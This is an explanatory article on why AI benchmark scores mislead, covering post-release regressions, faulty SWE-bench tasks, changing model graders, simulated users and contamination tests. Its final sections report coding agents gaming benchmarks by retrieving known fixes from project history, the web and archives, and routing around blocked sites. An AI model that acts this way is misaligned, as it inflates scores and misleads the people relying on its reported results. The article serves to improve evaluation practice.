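A model can pass every test before release and get worse afterwards without any change to its weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such cases from August and September 2025. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes three more, this time in the software around the model.

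| Problem | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | From 5 August 2025; fix began 4 September | Worse answers from Sonnet 4, for 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code |
| Compiler bug | From 25 August 2025; last rollback 12 September or later | Sometimes removed the most probable token; confirmed for Haiku 3.5, suspected for two other models |
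| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Faster but weaker answers in Claude Code |
| Deleted reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Forgetful, repetitive behaviour in sessions resumed after an hour's pause |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April 2026 | A 3% drop on one coding-related evaluation |

Users noticed the problem first both times. They began complaining in early August 2025, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual ones and didn't open an investigation until late August. A routine change on 29 August then made the routing fault much more common. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

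Anthropic's benchmarks missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and partly because the evaluations were too noisy. If the routing fault affects 0.8% of requests, a test with one request per task loses at most 0.8 points, which is less than the ordinary variation between two runs of most benchmarks. The faults also affected different platforms at different rates. The compiler bug depended on the batch size and on whether engineers had switched on debugging tools, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

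In 2026, the API was unaffected, so a test of the API alone would have found nothing wrong. The deletion bug got through code reviews, automated tests and internal use. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and it appeared only in sessions idle for over an hour, which few test suites include. The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found the 3% drop only when it ran a broader set of evaluations and removed the lines of the system prompt one at a time.

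OpenAI had a less clear-cut case in autumn 2025, when users complained that its coding agent Codex had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team found no single large cause. Older hardware performed slightly worse, so the team removed it. A sampling bug made the model switch languages mid-answer, but it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Performance also fell when a long session went through several rounds of compaction. Sessions had not become longer, but a growing share of them used compaction, and users were connecting more outside tools. Some complaints may therefore have come from changes in how people used Codex, which a fixed set of short test tasks would not have shown.

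### A scheduled check of the deployed model

A team can check whether the deployed model still matches the tested one by running a fixed set of probe tasks on a schedule and comparing the results with a saved baseline.

1. Run the probe tasks many times on the version that passed the release tests, and save every result. Besides the settings that belong with any published score, record the engine, its version and the chat template. For a service run by someone else, Pape and colleagues also recommend recording the date and any version code in the response. With a router, the record should also show which provider answered each request.
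2. Check the requests before the answers. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* describes a test that sends forbidden sampling settings to a vendor and confirms that the vendor rejects them. The Codex team compared the raw tokens reaching its model across several months of software versions. It found two extra line breaks, which turned out to be harmless.
3. Include long answers, tool calls, resumed sessions and images if the product handles them, because each can fail while the others work.
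4. Send the probes by the same route as customers' requests, through the finished product as well as the API. Cover every provider and type of hardware, and spread the probes over the day.
5. Set the alarm threshold from the normal variation between runs, and decide beforehand who will act on it.

Suppose a team has 500 probe tasks and its model solves 90% of them on average. If the model has about the same chance on every task, the standard error of one daily run is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or 1.3 points. The tasks never change, so data noise doesn't matter. An alarm set 1.96 standard errors below the baseline would go off by chance about nine times a year, and people would soon ignore it. At three standard errors, or 4 points, false alarms should come less than once a year.

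That threshold would catch a serious fault within a day, but it would catch a 2-point decline on only about 7% of days. The team can add a second alarm for the average of the last seven days, which has a standard error of 0.5 points. If this alarm is also set at three standard errors, or 1.5 points, it would catch a lasting 2-point decline about 80% of the time once the decline had affected a full week of runs.

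Whether probes catch a routing fault also depends on when they run. If a fault affects 16% of requests and turns half of the answers that would have been right into wrong ones, the score falls by about 7 points, well past the daily threshold. But Anthropic's routing fault affected 16% of requests in its worst hour, and a team that runs all its probes in a single hour could miss such a fault if few requests are affected then.

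A pass rate on 500 tasks would not reveal a fault that affects 0.8% of requests or fewer. Direct checks of the output work better. Thai characters in an English answer, a badly formed tool call or an answer that stops in mid-sentence almost never occur when a service is working properly, so even a handful suggests a fault. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its release process and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Customer complaints also help if engineers can trace them. OpenAI changed its feedback command so that its team could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that produced it.

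When an alarm goes off, the team should immediately repeat the probes on both the deployed service and a reference copy with the saved settings. If both scores have fallen, the cause is probably something they share, such as the harness or the grader. If only the deployed service is worse, it's usually sensible to undo the latest change, even before the cause is known. Anthropic did this for Sonnet 4 in 2025, although it had been unable to reproduce the compiler bug on that model.

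## Finding faulty tasks and grading errors

Faulty tasks can make a score wrong even when the harness, the sandbox and the serving stack all work properly. Correct answers fail when the hidden tests are too strict, or when the task description omits or misstates something the tests check. Tests can also be too weak to expose mistakes, so wrong answers pass.

Suppose a model truly solves a share q of the tasks, and the grader rejects a share r of its correct answers and accepts a share w of its wrong ones. Then

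measured score = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)w

Suppose grading rejects 10% of correct solutions (r) and accepts 20% of wrong ones (w). A model that truly solves 70% of the tasks then scores 69%, and the errors are easy to miss because they nearly cancel. But a model that solves 95% scores only 86.5%, and one that solves 30% scores 41%. Error rates that are the same for every model therefore make strong and weak models look more alike, here shrinking the gap between them from 65 points to 45.5.

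### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's February 2026 audit covered the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests were too strict. In one of these, the model has to make a diagram feature in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, take account of type hints. The hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the original programmer wrote as part of the fix but which the task description never mentions. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails with an import error before the tests check any of its work.

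In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't specify. For example, one task is based on a code change that fixed three bugs in the maths library SymPy, and its tests cover all three although its description mentions only one. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

If no model can solve any of the 82 tasks fairly, the highest fair score is 418 out of 500, or about 84%. This limit seemed to fit the evidence at the time, since the best published score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months.

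### Scores above the ceiling

In April 2026 Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, wrote on Hacker News that SWE-bench Verified was "now saturated at 93.9%". Anthropic's June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists that score for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and 95.5% for Mythos 5, averaged over five trials.

Even if Mythos 5 solved all 418 other tasks, it must have passed at least 59 of the 82 that the engineers called faulty. Only 33 of the 82 were faulty for reasons other than overly strict tests, so at least 26 of the faulty tasks it passed must have had overly strict tests.

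There are several possible explanations. The model may have seen the fixes in training, which is how OpenAI explains GPT-5.2 solving 31 tasks that the audit had marked as almost impossible. Some tasks may be unfair but not impossible. A model can sometimes guess a function name from the surrounding code's conventions, and a thorough programmer who fixes one SymPy bug may notice the other two. OpenAI's selection included tasks that o3 solved in some runs but not others, so o3 may have passed a few of the faulty ones. The engineers may also have been too quick to call some tasks faulty.

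The total score can't show which of these is right, but individual answers can help. If a fix contains an arbitrary name that appears nowhere in the description or the code, memory is a more likely explanation than skill. However, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that outsiders can't check this across the benchmark because OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task.

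Models can clearly score above 84%, but doing so doesn't prove that a model cheated or that the audit was wrong. The faulty tasks make differences between top scores hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6%, about seven points less than Mythos 5. If both models solve nearly all the sound tasks, most of that gap comes from the faulty ones, where good guesses and memory matter more than programming ability.

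### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

In July 2026, OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter examined the task descriptions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Agents built on Codex then investigated each flagged task several times inside its codebase, where they could run the tests and check whether nearby code supplied a missing detail. A researcher then made the final decision. This process marked 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) as broken.

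Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and marked 249 (34.1% of the benchmark) as broken. They formed an opinion from the description, tests and reference solution before seeing the automated analysis, which made them less likely to just agree with it. The estimate of about 30% that led OpenAI to withdraw its recommendation lies between the two results.

The engineers and the agents disagreed most about weak tests, which the engineers judged to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Weak tests raise scores, so tasks with this fault must be subtracted from the faulty total when calculating the score ceiling. That leaves 23% to 25% of tasks that may reject correct answers, which puts the ceiling at 75% to 77%. The best published score, 80.3%, was already above that range. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole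 set, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, which is roughly consistent with OpenAI's result.

### Wrong answers that pass

Faults that inflate scores get less attention, perhaps because people don't complain when a model passes. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looked for these faults by having GPT-5 write additional tests for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 first wrote tests for code that the fix affects but the existing tests never run. It then wrote plausible but wrong fixes that passed the tests, and added more tests to catch them.

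The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 answers from the leaderboard's top 30 agents that had previously passed, or about one in five. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. Of the 100 rejected answers the team read, 47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete fixes.

Stricter tests can also reject correct answers. The team found that its new tests were too strict for 53 of the 500 tasks, and corrected them before calculating these results. Excluding those tasks lowers the rejected share to 15%. Some of the remaining rejections are also debatable. In a task about passing a database password to another program, 25 answers failed because they didn't convert a non-text password, such as a number, into text. The reference solution does this, but the study's summary of the issue doesn't mention such passwords. OpenAI's reviewers might have called that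 test unfair. The true share of wrong passes may therefore be somewhat below 20%, though it is still large enough to matter.

Estimates also depend on how thorough the audit is. *UTBoost* (2025), an earlier attempt to strengthen the tests, found 169 wrongly accepted answers on Verified, and correcting them changed 24% of the leaderboard ranks. When Yu and colleagues ran UTBoost's tests on their own 11,041 answers, the tests rejected only 105.

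A passing answer may also fall short of what a project needs. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that project maintainers would reject about half of the passing answers written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. Unlike human programmers, the agents had no chance to respond to feedback, so METR does not regard the rejection rate as evidence of a fundamental limit on their ability.

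### Auditing passes as well as failures

OpenAI's 59.4% fault rate applies only to the 138 tasks it audited, which were difficult for o3. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. The audit did not cover the other 362 tasks, where weak tests would most often go unnoticed. A team that examines only failures will mostly find errors whose correction would raise the score.

Checking only one model's failures also favours that model. The invented models A and B from the section on chance solve 350 and 360 of 500 tasks. B alone solves 58 tasks, A alone solves 48, and neither solves 92. Suppose B's developer reviews only B's 140 failures and removes a quarter of them as faulty, 12 that A had solved and 23 that neither had. On the remaining 465 tasks, B scores 77.4% and A scores 72.7%, so B's lead grows from 2 points to 4.7. If the developer also reviewed the 58 tasks that only B solved and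 removed 14 of them, B would score 76.7% and A 74.9%, a lead of 1.8 points.

A fairer audit could go like this.

1. Put each task's reference solution and an unchanged copy of the project through the grader. The reference solution should pass and the unchanged copy should fail.
2. Draw a random sample of passes and failures from every model in the comparison, and hide the models' names from the reviewers.
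3. Have at least two people judge each task before they see any automated analysis. For a failure, they should ask if a correct answer written from the description alone would pass. For a pass, they should check that the answer does what the description asks, with extra tests where possible.
4. Estimate the two error rates separately and apply each to the group it came from.
5. Repair faulty tasks, or remove them for every model. Try any new test on several different correct answers, since it may be too strict.
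6. Rescore all the models on the cleaned set. Stored answers are enough if only the tests have changed, but the models need a new attempt if the description has changed.
7. Publish the original and cleaned scores, with a list of what changed and why. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to do this.

Suppose reviewers check 60 of A's 150 failures and find that 12 were correct answers. They also check 60 of its 350 passes and find six wrong ones. Scaled up, that is 30 wrongly failed tasks and 35 wrongly passed ones, so A's corrected score is 345 out of 500, or 69%. An audit of the failures alone would have put it at 76%. Because the samples are small, the corrected score has a margin of error of about five points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the passes, because each reviewed pass represents nearly six tasks and each reviewed failure only 2.5. Any extra reviewing time is therefore best spent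 on passes.

Cleaned scores can be used to compare models that were all rescored on the same set of tasks. They aren't directly comparable with older scores, because removing tasks usually changes the difficulty of the test.

### When the grader is a model

No test suite can grade an essay or a research plan, so evaluators often use another model as the grader. When the grader's developer updates it, the same answers can get different scores.

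A newer grader isn't reliably stricter or better. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five updates to models that graded essays, and four of them clearly changed how well the models agreed with human graders. Agreement rose when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced version 4, then fell by more when 4.6 replaced 4.5. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) also found that newer versions weren't consistently better at judging relevance.

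Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals, then compared the top 30% that each version would select. The update changed 37% of the selection for Qwen, 39% for Gemma and 59% for Mistral. Running the same version twice also changes the selection, but the updates added 12, 35 and 14 percentage points, respectively, beyond that. The new Mistral almost stopped telling proposals apart. It gave 93% of them the same score, even though it wrote specific comments on each one. An evaluator who looked only at the average score would have concluded that it had become more lenient.

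An evaluator can detect changes in grading by saving every answer and regrading it with the updated grader. Suppose an old model scored 62% last year and a new model scores 66% today under an updated grader. If the old model's saved answers now score 65%, three of the four points between the models came from the grader update.

Zhang and Yang propose a cheaper check of about 200 gradings on a fixed set that includes known good and known bad items:

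- If more than half of the scores are the same, or the grader barely separates good items from bad ones, don't use it.
- If the new version changes the order of the items more than a second run of either version does, keep the old grader or regrade everything with the new one.
- If the order is stable but more than 10% of the items cross the pass mark, adjust the new scores to the old scale.

They chose these limits after seeing much of their data. A small check can also understate the problem. When they replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, which graded more strictly, 12.5% of the 48 items in the check crossed the threshold. On a larger set, 33% did, and adjusting the scores only reduced that to 19%. For a release decision, regrading all the stored answers from every model is safer. Human graders should also grade a sample of the answers on which the versions disagree, because regrading can show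 that scores have changed but not which version is right.

Other checks apply even if the grader never changes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked MiniMax-M2.7 to pick the better of two answers and found that it changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places. Evaluators should therefore grade each pair in both orders. They should also save the grader's raw replies and count the unreadable ones. In one of the study's experiments, the software counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A, and without the raw replies the team couldn't tell how often this had happened. Asking the same grader repeatedly and taking a majority vote helped little, because the grader tended to repeat its errors. With the small model Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five.

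### Simulated users

In τ-bench and its successors, a model plays the customer whom the agent has to help. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, tested the same GPT-5.5 agent with seven different simulated customers on 375 tasks. Its average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, and its score on retail tasks ranged from 58.8% to 88.6%. The agent attempted each task only once with each customer, but chance is very unlikely to explain differences that large.

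The simulated customer broke its instructions in 24.4% of the successful conversations. Most often it gave information too early, for example by opening with a name and phone number that the agent was supposed to ask for. This hardly affected the pass rate, but the agent made about one fewer tool call in successful attempts. On telecom tasks the agent scored 94.7% whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1 mini played the customer, but Sonnet followed all its instructions in only 47% of those conversations, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 mini. These rates are approximate because Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and applied the criteria, with limited human checking.

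The effect was smaller in *AppWorld-UL* (2026), another benchmark in which agents consult a simulated user. A GPT-5.5 agent's scores had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across the models simulating the user, although it scored 39.2% with GPT-4.1 as the user and 44.5% with GPT-5. A manual check of 312 of the simulated users' replies found four errors.

An evaluator can't use stored answers to correct for a change of simulated user, because the agent would have acted differently after a different reply. The evaluator has to keep the simulator's version fixed or rerun every model after an update. They should also read some successful conversations as well as failed ones. Even a simulator that follows its instructions may be easier to deal with than a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks.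 The simulators volunteered more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. A company that plans to release a customer-service agent should therefore also test it with real people.

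## Finding out whether the model had access to the answers

Even with sound tasks and a reliable grader, a score is misleading if the model had access to the answers, either through contamination in training or through runtime leakage. An evaluator can stop most runtime leakage by changing the test environment. Contamination is harder to address, partly because usually only the developer knows what was in the training data.

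### Searching the training data

A developer can search the training data for the benchmark's tasks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates, and tasks with the same meaning in different words.

Developers also have to decide how much overlap to accept. According to *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026), the developers of the open model Tulu 3 drop a training dataset if it overlaps with more than 2% of their evaluation suite. Under the same limit for a 500-task benchmark, a dataset could still contain ten of the tasks unless the developers also deleted the matching items.

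The comparison of 1,535 tasks used the problem statements but not the reference answers, so it would miss contamination where an answer appears in the training data without its question. This is a real possibility for SWE-bench because its reference solutions are part of popular projects' public code.

Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap* that outsiders usually can't search a model's training data for test questions. Of the 30 models they examined, only nine came with public information about overlap. Four of these had open training data, and the developers of the other five had published their overlap figures and how they measured them.

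### Eliciting memorised text

An evaluator who doesn't have the training data can try to make the model reproduce the benchmark. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual design, which pairs a prompt that steers the model towards the text with an altered version for comparison. If a model consistently picks a question's original wording over equally good paraphrases, it has probably seen the original.

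In February 2026, OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorized SWE-bench Verified, checking one task at a time.

1. GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, reference solution and tests.
2. Over 15 turns, GPT-5 tried different prompts to draw out details from the target model, and adapted its approach to the replies.
3. A judge model rated each reply by how much new information about the task it contained.
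4. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. People reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

All three models reproduced details of at least some tasks. In one example, Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's ID and returned the details of the description and the exact code change. Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function for another task and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. The published example for GPT-5.2 is weaker evidence because its prompt included most of the issue's title, which suggests the fix by saying that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. But GPT-5.2 also included a check for a missing password, which the title doesn't mention.

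The same probe found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI didn't say how many of the 500 Verified tasks each model recalled.

A negative result from such a probe is hard to interpret, because a model may have safeguards against reciting text from its training data. A positive result can also mislead if a capable model works out the missing text instead of remembering it.

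### Why recall does not give the number of points

A recall test gives the same result whether memory raised a model's score a little or a lot. Suppose a model can recite the fixes for 100 of 500 tasks and solves 90 of those 100. If it would have solved 85 of them without having seen the fixes, memory added five tasks, or one percentage point. If it would have solved only 40, memory added 50 tasks, or ten percentage points.

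A model can also benefit from text that it can't recite. The tests for one SWE-bench Verified task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't clearly specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the web framework Django added this parameter around version 4.1. Knowledge of the release notes was enough to help, even without a memory of the fix.

To estimate how many points the exposure added, an evaluator needs to know what the model would have scored without it. A developer could train a second copy of the model without the benchmark, but this is far too expensive for a large model. Instead, an evaluator can compare scores on tasks the model may have seen with scores on similar tasks it can't have seen, which is more practical.

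### Statistical tests on likelihood and question order

Some tests use the probability a model assigns to each word of a text. A model tends to assign higher probabilities to text from its training data than to comparable new text, but it also assigns high probabilities to simple or common phrases that were not in its training data verbatim.

*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on 11 older open models whose training data is public. It measured each method by AUC, the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen seen dataset above an unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Average probability alone reached 0.59, and correcting for how predictable the text is raised this to 0.76. Tests on single questions are especially unreliable because a model usually sees most of its training text only once, as *Detecting Data Contamination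 in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) explains.

Another test uses the order of the questions. Benchmark makers usually publish the questions in a file, in an arbitrary order. If the model assigns a much higher probability to that order than to random reorderings, it was probably trained on the file. Difficulty and style can't explain the difference, because the questions are the same in every ordering. But the test can miss a model that was trained on the questions one at a time or in a different order. It also requires access to the model's probabilities, which the major providers increasingly restrict.

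A newer approach adds other items from the same dataset to the prompt. These usually help a model predict unfamiliar text because it picks up the topic and style, but they tend to make predictions worse on memorised text by interfering with recall. In the comparison by Lau and colleagues, CoDeC, a method that uses probabilities, reached an AUC of 0.96. Their own version, which needs only the model's output, reached 0.95. But their unseen datasets were all newer than the models, so differences between older and newer text may have made seen and unseen datasets easier to tell apart.

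The method failed on leading commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 mostly answered as an assistant instead of continuing the text. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, the method gave similar scores to text they had very probably seen and to new text from 2026. It scored MMLU, a widely copied test of general knowledge, no higher than the new text on any of the five models. This is only weak evidence that they never saw MMLU, because the method has little to measure when a model already predicts nearly every word correctly.

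### When "no evidence" means a weak test

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the number of tasks that a statistical test needs. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, it is approximately

m = (2.49 / (α × e))²

Here m is the number of tasks and α is the share of the benchmark that the model has seen. The detector's strength, e, is the difference between its average results on seen and unseen tasks, divided by the standard deviation of its results on unseen tasks.

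If e is 0.5 (an invented value) and the model saw 10% of the benchmark, the test needs about 2,470 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 500 tasks, the test has that chance only if the model saw at least 22% of them, or about 110 tasks. A developer could therefore truthfully report "no evidence of contamination" even if the model had seen 50 of the 500 answers.

The formula is only a rough guide. It assumes a large supply of tasks the model is known not to have seen, and it gave the wrong sample sizes in all nine experiments where Shihab and colleagues could properly test it. Simulating the planned test worked better.

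They also recommend checking whether a simple classifier can tell the seen and unseen texts apart without using the model. In six of their own tests it could, because the two groups came from different sources. A detector may then be picking up the difference in source rather than what the model memorised. Such errors are common. In a study they cite of 25 models, only 201 of 335 contamination audits reached the right conclusion.

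### Tasks from before and after the training cutoff

A model can't have trained on tasks written after its training ended. If it scores much lower on those tasks than on older ones, contamination is one explanation. Another is that the newer tasks are harder, which is likely when benchmark makers try to keep up with better models. The date training ended can also be uncertain, since some developers don't publish it.

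An older model can help to separate contamination from difficulty. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a new model scores 70% on tasks from 2025, which it may have seen, and 58% on tasks from 2026. A model whose training ended in 2024 scores 55% and 47%. Both sets are new to the older model, so its 8-point drop reflects difficulty. The new model's score drops by 12 points, and the estimate attributes the extra 4 to contamination. This assumes that the harder tasks would lower both models' scores by the same amount, which is less plausible the further apart the models are in ability.

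### A parallel test written from scratch

Evaluators have more control over difficulty if they write the new tasks themselves. The best-known example is GSM1k, which Zhang, Da and colleagues built to mirror the school maths benchmark GSM8K (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). Human writers saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones with a set number of solution steps, without help from any language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the answers differed. The team then did a further quality check and selected problems so that their answers matched GSM8K's in size, which left 1,205 of the original 2,108.

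The team checked in three ways whether the new problems matched those in GSM8K. People who tried to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, volunteers solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new set was probably no harder. Two models that predate GSM8K's publication also did about equally well on both sets.

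Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Most versions of the Phi and Mistral models showed a drop, while the leading models of the time showed almost none. With about 1,200 problems in each set, a model that scores around 80% could show a gap of less than three points by chance. Models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, which suggests memorisation, though the relationship was loose.

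A small gap doesn't prove that a model never saw the benchmark. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it's unlikely that the company kept the benchmark out of the training data for that model alone. The team thought it more likely that a strong enough model can solve new problems of this kind whether or not it has seen the old ones. If so, contamination was present but added few points.

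School arithmetic is now too easy to tell leading models apart. The method still works for harder subjects, but writing and checking hundreds of realistic software tasks costs much more than doing the same for arithmetic problems.

### Giving every model the same task training

A model can also have an advantage because it trained on many tasks of the same type as the benchmark's, even if it never saw the benchmark itself. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". It makes comparisons misleading when one model has had much more of this training than another, though they don't regard it as cheating. They propose giving every model the same additional training on similar tasks before comparing them.

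They tested the idea on 56 models, which they divided into those trained before and after November 2023. Around that time, developers began to report adding exercises and question formats to the main training data. To compare old and new models at equal training cost, they fitted

A = a × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is the score, C is the computing power used in training, c is the point at which scores rise above guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K.

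The team then trained all the models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions before comparing them on MMLU, and on about 600,000 maths problems before comparing them on GSM8K. The newer models' advantage became small and statistically insignificant on both. When the team gave this training only to a group of older models, those models gained a lead much like that of the newer ones. Training all the models further removed this lead.

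Another experiment suggests that the advantage came from familiarity with the format more than from memorised answers. On two other benchmarks, newer models showed a clear advantage only after the team rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice style.

Equal training therefore corrects for unequal practice, but it can't replace a test on new tasks because it doesn't erase answers that a model has memorised.

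Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. With it, two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 88% of the time on average, up from about 76% without it. These percentages are converted from Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, which rose from 0.52 to 0.76. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

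The choice of training data can change the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its score on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. They propose a method that needs only one example with a known answer. After learning from that example, the model practises on the benchmark's questions and treats its most common answer to each as correct.

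With this method, an average lead of 27 points for specially trained maths models over their base model almost vanished. The 27-point figure comes from scores in earlier papers, so differences in test setup may account for part of the lead. Models trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model kept a real advantage. In one measurement, the method required 6.6 times the resources of an ordinary test, compared with 32 times for conventional training. The method doesn't suit coding tasks, where the most common answer is a poor guide to the correct one.

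Equal training can also show whether a model scored low because it lacked the knowledge or because the format was unfamiliar, which matters for dangerous-capability tests. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed hazardous biology from a model's training data, and the model then did poorly on a multiple-choice test of that subject. After training it further on nearly 99,000 general multiple-choice examples, they concluded that it most likely lacked the knowledge.

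The method has limited use in release decisions because many providers don't let outsiders train their models and many benchmarks have no suitable training data. Another limitation is that it measures what a model could do after further training. A company that plans to adapt a model needs to know this, but one that will use the model as supplied should rely on the ordinary score.

### Answers in the sandbox and on the web

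Coding benchmarks built from public projects are especially open to runtime leakage, because the real fix already exists. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a case at Poolside, which develops coding models. Over one weekend of training, a model's score on SWE-bench Pro rose by about 20 points to roughly 64%. The sandbox contained the project's full change history, including changes made after the bug report, and the model had learned to look up the fix there.

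Even with the later history removed, agents looked for the fix in the project's public copy and, when Poolside blocked that site, in package registries and web archives. Blocking sites was also awkward because the test's setup and grading needed some of them. Poolside saw similar behaviour in other companies' agents.

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports a 2026 audit by Cursor, which makes a code editor and sells its own coding model. An auditing agent read 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro tasks by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The auditor saw the task and everything Claude did, but not whether the attempt passed. It concluded that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. Claude took the fix from the public web in 57% of all attempts and from the project's history in 9%. Cursor gives no error rate for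 the auditor.

Cursor then repeated the test in a sealed environment. It replaced each project's history with a single starting version and blocked all network access except to approved package registries.

| Model | Score with open access | Score in the sealed environment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's model) | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |

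Cursor has a commercial interest in showing that a rival's scores are inflated, but its own model's score fell further than Opus 4.8's, which makes the finding more credible. The effect also varies a lot between models. Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, so open access can distort comparisons between versions of the same model.

Opus 4.8 often looked up fixes for tasks it could solve without them, so the 63% figure overstates how much of its score depended on retrieved fixes. An 87.1% score on 731 tasks is about 637 successes, and roughly 400 of them used the retrieved fix. In the sealed environment, the model solved only about 103 fewer tasks. Even if all the lost tasks came from those 400, it still solved about three quarters of them without the fix.

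The 14.1-point difference isn't an exact measure of leakage either. Sealing can remove legitimate help, such as documentation and the source code of other software the project uses. A copied fix also passes hidden tests that wrongly reject other correct solutions, so some of the lost points may come from faulty tasks. But the approved package registries may contain later, corrected versions of a project, so some leakage may have remained.

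The test setup also affects whether agents can find answers and how often they look for them. Some of Cursor's sandboxes were older than a repair that removes later changes from SWE-bench's project histories. Agents also tried to retrieve answers more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping. At Poolside, an instruction not to use solutions to the specific task reduced the behaviour but didn't end it. Even so, such an instruction makes it clear that copying the fix breaks a rule.

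It isn't always obvious what counts as cheating. In one Terminal-Bench task about computer graphics, an agent found a well-known small program that solves a similar problem and used it for inspiration. Adams and colleagues point out that relating a new problem to a solved one is an important engineering skill.

### Leakage in web-search tests

An evaluator can't disconnect the internet in a test of web research. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for leaked answers to six medical benchmarks, mostly with the open agent Tongyi Deep Research. They distinguished search results that only pointed to a benchmark or exam site, pages that contained the question, and pages that contained both the question and its answer.

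The agent found both the question and the answer for about 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, a benchmark of Indian medical entrance exams, and for 1% to 8% in the other five benchmarks. A model judged whether a page revealed the answer. When checked against human reviewers on one benchmark, the model identified 83% of the leaks and had no false positives.

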